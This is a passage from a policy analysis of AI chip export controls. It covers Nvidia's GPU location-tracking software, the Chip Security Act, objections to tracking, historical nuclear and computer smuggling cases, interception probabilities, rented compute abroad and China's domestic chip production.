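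On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that buy GPUs and rent them out, as Megaspeed did. The software is free and estimates location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are where they should be.

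Nvidia made the announcement three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate. It did not give a starting date or list the chips concerned, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it did not disclose any penalties for companies that refuse. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a figure no outsider has checked. Megaspeed alone had imported more than that. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can sign their reports, according to Voltgrid News, so the requirement may do little to track H100s like those in the Lui case.

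Rajaraman and colleagues also object that an operator can disable or remove software that runs on its own machines. This matters less if Nvidia refuses to supply companies whose chips stop reporting. A company that kept placing orders, as OBON allegedly did, would have had to explain the missing reports before it could buy more chips. The threat of losing future supply would be less of a deterrent to a front company that planned a single purchase.

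### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The bill does not require electronic tracking, though it is often described as a tracking law. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the data centre, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and timed replies to a trusted server as acceptable mechanisms, and it lets the department accept others. The March 2026 version would give the department up to a year to impose a requirement that allows "reliable verification" of diversion, as far as practicable.

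Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them, and that a year is too long. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the first point is a good one. The dummy servers show what a company can do with advance notice. The department could require surprise visits in its own rules, because the bill does not forbid them.

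In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in technical discussions. He recalls them saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Nvidia later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory, which makes Foster's account more believable, at least for newer chips. It was still fair to call the method's resistance to cheating untested.

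By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to put it in the final package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement could come as late as December 2027.

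The act would help the authorities find diverted chips but would not let them switch the chips off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to confirm that it has a valid licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

### Objections to tracking

Some buyers may not want an American company or government to know where their computers are. How much this matters depends on the design. A delay measurement reveals only a rough location, and Avellar and Grunewald class it as much less intrusive than a visit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that timed replies protect privacy and would not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for the measurement alone, but Nvidia's software also collects other data, such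 as power use and temperature, and a customer might reasonably object to that even if they don't mind confirming which country a chip is in.

Tracking can also create new security weaknesses. An attacker who gained control of the servers that time the replies could falsify the results, and one who extracted a chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. A system that can stop chips from working is more dangerous than one that only locates them, because a fault or an attack could shut down a legitimate data centre. Nvidia has said its software contains no "kill switch", according to Wccftech. Foster's proposed licences and the permits in the 5G design would both need much stronger protection than a location check.

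The industry's main fear is losing sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company that sells Nvidia equipment in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Supporters of the act likewise argue that if BIS can see where chips are, it can safely approve more exports.

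Three technology companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that better verification would increase chip sales, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays an NBC report. All three develop location technology and acknowledged that they would profit. Neither side has measured the effect on sales. The direct cost looks small. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The higher annual figure is about the price of 45 of the servers in the Lui case.

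Owners with enough money and skill may be able to tamper with the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chips, like the IAEA's seals and cameras, should reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. This makes sense where inspectors can later examine the chip, but it is of little use once the chip is in a country that will not let them in.

The hardest objection to answer is that a new rule can't bring back chips already sold, including the several hundred thousand that had probably reached China by the end of 2025. Their owners have no reason to install an update that reports them. The March version of the bill covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it might reach some older chips when they change hands lawfully. Supporters' only other reply is that chips age quickly, so those sold after the rule takes effect will soon provide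 most of the world's AI computing power.

### Checking an international agreement

Governments might one day agree to limit the development of the most advanced AI systems, and would then want to verify that others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting by locating the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips, and developers may be able to train one large AI system across many small sites.

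Inspectors could start tracking chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Under export controls, American officials can do this only in countries that let them in, so in practice they check whether chips are missing from Malaysia or Singapore. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could also look for the missing chips in China.

Even then, inspectors could miss undeclared chips. In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose monitoring chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know how many there should be.

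An agreement might also restrict what the chips do. A data centre could keep records of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. The agreement could also limit the connections between groups of chips, which would make it hard to train a large system but still allow people to use a finished one. Scher and Thiergart warn that most such methods need years of research.

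Ansari reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing 20 proposals for controlling AI through hardware. Those a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter on each chip, are also the least developed. By one estimate he cites, chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. He worries that by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and that a treaty would have to cover factories that current export controls can't reach.

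## Do the historical cases show that export controls on AI chips must fail?

The history of smuggled centrifuges, chemicals and computers suggests a simple argument against export controls on AI chips:

1. Determined buyers have beaten export controls before.
2. AI chips are no easier to detect than the items those buyers obtained.
3. Any leak defeats the purpose of a control.

The historical cases show only that some determined buyers succeeded, not that export controls on AI chips must fail. Chips are hard to catch at a border, but a purchase of 100,000 is much harder to hide than a single crate. A small illicit transfer also usually matters far less for chips than for bomb material.

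### Whether determined buyers always succeed

All nine states with nuclear weapons used people, information, equipment or technology from elsewhere to build them, as Boureston and Russell point out in *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation*. Some of this help is weak evidence about export controls. For example, Soviet spies stole information from the American wartime bomb project, a theft that no customs service could have prevented.

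A list of nuclear-armed states also leaves out the buyers who failed to get a bomb. Libya paid Khan's network for a complete weapons programme but never assembled a working enrichment plant. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, makes a stronger argument against relying on controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. A government that can make its own centrifuges doesn't need to smuggle them, so better customs work would not stop it. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp called the belief that most countries need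 imports to develop nuclear weapons "misguided".

Centrifuges also made enrichment much easier to hide. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used an older method, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. In a comparison quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp says that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million.

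In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton thinks developing enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars. The two figures measure different things, since a government has to develop a working centrifuge before it can build a cafeteria-sized plant full of them. Many states could afford even the higher figure.

Kemp leaves some room for controls. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the hard part was now running a research programme. He said Libya, and possibly Iraq, seemed to have failed because of their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. According to LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he recommended shifting the emphasis from restricting supply to influencing what governments want.

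In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery goes further and argues that Khan's sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He points out that Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a complicated centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to build it. Kemp estimates that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, while the simpler machines that other countries designed themselves took an average of two. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties. The network's customers also all used the same parts, so Western agencies knew what to look for.

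The design may explain only part of the gap between six years and two, because the countries also differed in industry, money and management. Albright and Hinderstein reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Iran, doubting that it could have developed centrifuges without Khan. Montgomery's observation that governments strengthened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme, and again after discovering Khan's network, is better supported. Those changes may make a method that worked for one buyer less effective for the next.

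Kemp's argument is also harder to apply to AI chips, because producing the material for a bomb is a fixed goal that a centrifuge design from the 1960s can still meet. A company that wants to build the best AI system needs chips about as good as its rivals', and those keep improving. Soviet engineers had the same problem when they copied Western computers. But if the worry is an AI system with one particular dangerous ability, the goal is fixed again. Older chips may eventually be enough to reach it, especially if developers find more efficient ways to use them.

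### Whether chips are as hard to detect

An AI server is at least as hard to stop at a border as a centrifuge part. A smuggler can describe it accurately in the shipping papers and lie only about where it will go next. Spector and Murauskaite concluded that dual-use nuclear goods hidden in the enormous volume of lawful trade would remain very hard to detect without guidance from intelligence or law-enforcement agencies. The same is probably true of AI servers, since the lawful trade in them is also large.

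But a buyer who wants a large computing cluster needs many servers. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, needs 12,500 servers. If each server weighs about 130 kilograms, the servers weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes in total without packaging.

| Item | Approximate mass |
|---|---|
| The IAEA's "significant quantity" of uranium-235 | 25 kg |
| One server with eight GPUs | 130 kg |
| The heaviest carton normal in a diplomatic bag, according to the Swiss in 1984 | 200 kg (450 pounds) |
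| 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers | 1,600 tonnes |
| The sugar aboard the *Chong Chon Gang* | 10,000 tonnes |

The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Acton reports that some experts consider this figure too high, even for a country building its first weapon. Twenty-five kilograms of AI servers would contain only one or two GPUs.

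The Swiss limit would allow one server per carton but not two, so moving 100,000 GPUs this way would take 12,500 cartons. In 1987, the State Department sent and received that many diplomatic bags in about five weeks. A government could hide a few servers among its ordinary bags, but it could hardly hide 12,500.

A freight company could carry 1,600 tonnes without difficulty. At 25 tonnes per shipping container, the load would fill about 65 containers, or somewhat more because packaged servers are bulky. The *Chong Chon Gang* carried six times that weight in sugar. The weight of a large cluster makes suitcases and diplomatic bags impractical, but smugglers have mostly used freight anyway.

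The size of the purchase is a better clue than the weight of the cargo. At the price in the Lui case, 12,500 servers would cost $3.5 billion. Only a few companies make the chips, so they can notice orders of that size from an unknown firm. Nuclear suppliers are much more scattered. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states can manufacture at least some of the dual-use components used in nuclear facilities, and a seller in one of them may see only a small part of what a weapons programme is buying.

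The servers would also draw about 125 megawatts, at 10 kilowatts each, before any cooling. In this respect, a large data centre is more like the plant at Oak Ridge than like Kemp's cafeteria. Such a large power draw would help investigators find the data centre if its owner had to hide it. Iraq had to hide its centrifuges from the IAEA, but a Chinese company can run smuggled chips in an ordinary data centre because Chinese law doesn't forbid their sale and no foreign inspector can demand to see them. The power requirement is more useful for checking whether the declared destination could run the servers, as with OBON, which apparently lacked the capacity in Thailand.

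### Whether any leak defeats the purpose

A small leak can defeat a control if the buyer needs only a small quantity, as with material for one bomb or a living culture, or if the item helps the buyer make many other things. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) describes how nine machine tools, worth $17 million, made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. The distance at which the US Navy could detect them fell from a hundred miles to about five. The US Defense Department estimated that compensating for this would cost $30 billion.

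The effect of these nine machines is probably overstated. "Twenty times quieter" may be another way of describing the fall in range, and Soviet intelligence had also obtained Western acoustic equipment. But even if the machines caused only a tenth of the damage, the $17 million sale still cost the United States $3 billion.

AI chips differ from those machine tools. Each chip can do only a limited amount of computing per second and doesn't help its owner make more chips, so stopping half of a large flow of smuggled chips prevents about half of the gain in computing power.

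The usefulness of smuggled chips does not always grow in proportion to their number. Developers train leading AI models on large groups of closely connected chips, so small batches scattered around a country are less useful than the same number in one place. But anyone who has a finished model can copy it at almost no cost, so if a government wants to keep a particular kind of model from a rival, a single smuggled cluster large enough to train it could defeat the control. The rival would still need many more chips to run the model for millions of users.

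Chips also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas highly enriched uranium from the 1990s could still fuel a bomb. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, however, Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, note that American data centres were already retiring Nvidia's H200s while Chinese companies were short of computing power and could put the same model to good use. Old chips are therefore still worth smuggling, but a company that wants to keep up with American developers has to keep importing new ones.

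### One consignment and a hundred

A buyer who has to keep importing takes the same risk many times. If officials have a 2 per cent chance of stopping each consignment, a buyer who needs only one has a 98 per cent chance of getting it. If he needs 100, the chance that officials stop at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

If each of 100 consignments has a 2% chance of being stopped, the number that arrive depends on what happens after the first stop. If the smuggling continues, about 98 arrive. If the first stop ends the network, a consignment arrives only if it and all the earlier ones get through, so the average number that arrive is 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰⁰, or a little over 42.

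| Consignments planned | Chance of at least one stop | Average arriving if smuggling continues | Average arriving if the first stop ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 18% | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 87% | 98 | 42.5 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 980 | 49 |

If officials miss 98 per cent of the consignments they could stop, a buyer who splits 100,000 GPUs into 100 equal consignments will receive 98,000 on average if the network survives every stop, but only about 42,500 if the first stop ends it. In the second case, the average number of consignments that arrive can never exceed 49, however many the smuggler plans. Officials could therefore limit a long-running network quite severely even with this low rate of interception.

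The smuggler would do better to send fewer, larger consignments. If all 12,500 servers travelled together, they would have a 98 per cent chance of arriving, provided that officials were no more suspicious of a huge consignment than of a small one. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks, which would have left officials little time to interrupt the shipments.

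The calculation assumes that the odds stay constant and that the consignments are independent, and neither is likely to be quite true. A network tends to reuse its front companies, routes and papers, so if they fool officials once, they will probably do so again. If one network in 50 had an informant and lost every consignment, while the other 49 lost none, officials would still stop 2 per cent of consignments on average. But a network that sent 100 would have only a 2 per cent chance of losing any, instead of 87 per cent.

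A smuggler's risk of being caught can also grow over time, because each shipment adds payments, emails and people who know about the scheme. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier transactions, which may lead investigators to unknown suppliers and customers.

It is probably too optimistic to assume that the first stop ends the network. After the *BBC China* seizure in 2003, the centrifuge parts that officers had missed still went on to Libya. When American prosecutors shut down a group of chip dealers, other dealers can take over its customers. But the sharp rise in Chinese black-market prices after the Super Micro arrests suggests that other dealers did not quickly replace everything the buyers had lost. If so, chips fall somewhere between the table's last two columns.

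An investigation can also end a network without stopping any consignments, as the one that led to charges against Super Micro's co-founder and his associates may have done. The number of servers that arrive then depends on how long the investigation takes. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began 29 months before the indictment. A network that sends ten consignments a month would deliver 290 in that time, but only 60 if investigators needed six months.

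Low odds of getting caught also weaken deterrence. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity does. A dealer who expects to lose one consignment in 50 may well treat the loss as a business expense, even if those caught face long prison sentences.

### The argument from delay

Supporters of the controls can draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Export controls slowed earlier weapons programmes, and chips become outdated quickly, so even a short delay might keep China permanently behind.

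Spector and Murauskaite make a more modest case for delay. They accept that denying technology cannot by itself stop a new nuclear weapons programme, but think it can buy time for other measures. In their example, Iran's nuclear programme kept growing despite the controls until an interim agreement in November 2013 paused the most sensitive parts of it. They report that most observers credited economic sanctions with bringing Iran to the negotiations. They think efforts against smuggling "undoubtedly" helped to buy time, but do not estimate how much. The US Defense Department funded their study, though they openly describe the system's weaknesses.

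The evidence that controls delayed other weapons programmes is also weak, because the delays had several causes and hardly anyone has measured them. Even the six years that Pakistan's centrifuge took may have been due more to Khan's choice of design than to export controls.

The delay caused by a shortage is somewhat easier to calculate for AI than for weapons programmes. A weapons programme that lacks one essential part, as Libya lacked centrifuge rotors, may produce nothing at all. A company with half the chips it wanted can often train the same model in about twice the time. A moderate shortage therefore causes a moderate delay, which the company can shorten by improving its methods or giving other projects fewer chips.

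A delay is also worth more if a government knows what it wants to do with the time. In Iran's case, the aim was a political agreement. Tang and Tran argue that the American government has not decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops. Until it decides, nobody can say how long a delay must be for the controls to count as a success.

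Controls can also shorten the delay they cause by encouraging the buyer to become self-sufficient. Tang and Tran expect Chinese regulators to treat H200 imports as a stopgap while domestic production grows, and warn that stricter American conditions could speed up the shift to domestic chips. The United States would then lose influence over Chinese AI sooner. Montgomery raises a similar problem with controls in general, which is that a government that refuses to sell technology gives up the chance to make the buyer dependent, discourage it from developing its own, and monitor how it uses what it buys.

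### The cases nobody sees

Both arguments rely on the known cases, which leave out undiscovered smugglers but also buyers whom the controls deterred.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found evidence that much of a policy's success can be hard to see because it consists of deterrence. He used statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, cases of American sanctions, and studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. He concluded that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions had deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but that sanctions had not been effective at halting programmes already under way. The governments that started programmes despite the threat were mostly isolated and had little to lose from sanctions, so the sanctions that the United States imposed usually failed.

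The visible cases can be misleading because they leave out the governments that were deterred. Suppose 20 governments consider building nuclear weapons, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. Of the five that go ahead, four succeed. Someone who studies only those five programmes will find that sanctions failed 80 per cent of the time, even though 16 of the 20 governments, also 80 per cent, ended up without nuclear weapons.

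Export controls on chips may have hidden successes of the same kind. A large Chinese company with business abroad has more to lose from an American investigation than a small dealer in Shenzhen, so it may decide not to buy smuggled chips. When Chinese companies could lawfully import the weaker H20, they bought it in large quantities, which suggests that many of them preferred a worse chip to the trouble, price or risk of a smuggled one.

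Miller's result does not apply directly to chip controls, though. He studied economic and political sanctions rather than export controls, and the threat of sanctions worked best on states that depended on the United States for trade and security. China depends on the United States much less than South Korea and Taiwan did. The penalties for smuggling chips also fall mainly on dealers and companies rather than the Chinese government. A company that decides not to smuggle can still get computing power in other ways.

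The same bias affects the choice of historical examples. Khan's network, Iraq's chemical purchases and the Soviet VAX computers became famous because the buyers obtained at least part of what they wanted. A licence refusal that led an engineer to abandon a project probably left only a letter in a government archive. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often controls fail, but this bias doesn't show how many times controls worked without being noticed.

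### Rented computing abroad

A Chinese company can rent AI chips in another country without importing any. In February 2026, Tang and Tran called remote access a "path of least resistance" for customers who could not buy the chips. They cited reports that users linked to China had used intermediaries in countries with permissive rules to hide their identities from cloud companies. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling excludes rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about twice as much computing power abroad as smugglers have brought into China.

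Rented computing is easier to control than a smuggled chip in one respect, because a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately. A government can also attach conditions to chip exports to foreign data centres, as the United States did with its November 2026 rule. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted thought this was "quite doable".

Restricting foreigners who rent chips located in the United States is legally more complicated, because the chips don't leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by February 2026, would extend American export-control law to cloud computing.

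Tang and Tran's experts noted that if a customer split a large job among ten clusters to stay below a rental limit, the authorities might have to set the limit about ten times lower to catch it. The authorities would also need cloud companies to compare payments, timing and behaviour across accounts. These measures would expose many ordinary users, such as university researchers and start-ups, to more monitoring. Splitting a job also has a drawback for the customer, because distant clusters exchange data more slowly than chips in one building.

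Stricter rules on one source of computing can also push customers towards another. Tang and Tran predicted that more companies might turn to smuggled hardware if renting became harder, and that plentiful H200s in China would reduce demand for rented chips. The jump in black-market prices after the November rule fits this prediction, although prices had begun to rise months earlier. A fall in smuggling could mean that customers had found it easier to rent.

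### Data that travels to the chips

A company that trains a model abroad can send its data to the data centre over the internet or have an employee carry it on hard drives. At one gigabit per second, 100 terabytes would take about nine days to send, and the same amount would fit on a few large drives in hand luggage.

Customs officers who examined the drives would find ordinary storage devices. Even if they read the text on them, carrying it to Malaysia would not normally break a rule about chips. The company can bring the finished model home on drives too. Export controls on chips can affect this only by limiting who may use the machines in the data centre.

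### Chips made in China

China can also make its own AI chips, much as the governments Kemp studied could build their own centrifuges, but so far it has not been able to make enough. In early 2026, according to Tang and Tran, some researchers estimated that American policy would let Chinese customers buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to produce that year. The H200 also still had better software, worked better when many chips were connected together, and did more computing per unit of electricity. The gap was narrower for companies that had carefully adapted their work to Chinese chips.

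The Chinese government has been willing to accept some shortage now to build up its own industry. Tang and Tran cite reports that the government told companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and that it approved some imports only on the condition that companies also bought Chinese alternatives. Smuggled chips are outside this system, so they may reduce demand for Chinese chips in a way the government cannot easily manage.

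A modern chip factory is much harder to build than a basic centrifuge plant. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the plant in Kemp's example, while chip-making depends on specialised equipment from a small number of foreign companies. The United States was restricting exports of that equipment to some Chinese buyers before it restricted AI chips in 2022. But one machine that gets through these controls can help make chips for years. CoCom faced the same problem with Soviet purchases of furnaces and crystal-growing machines.
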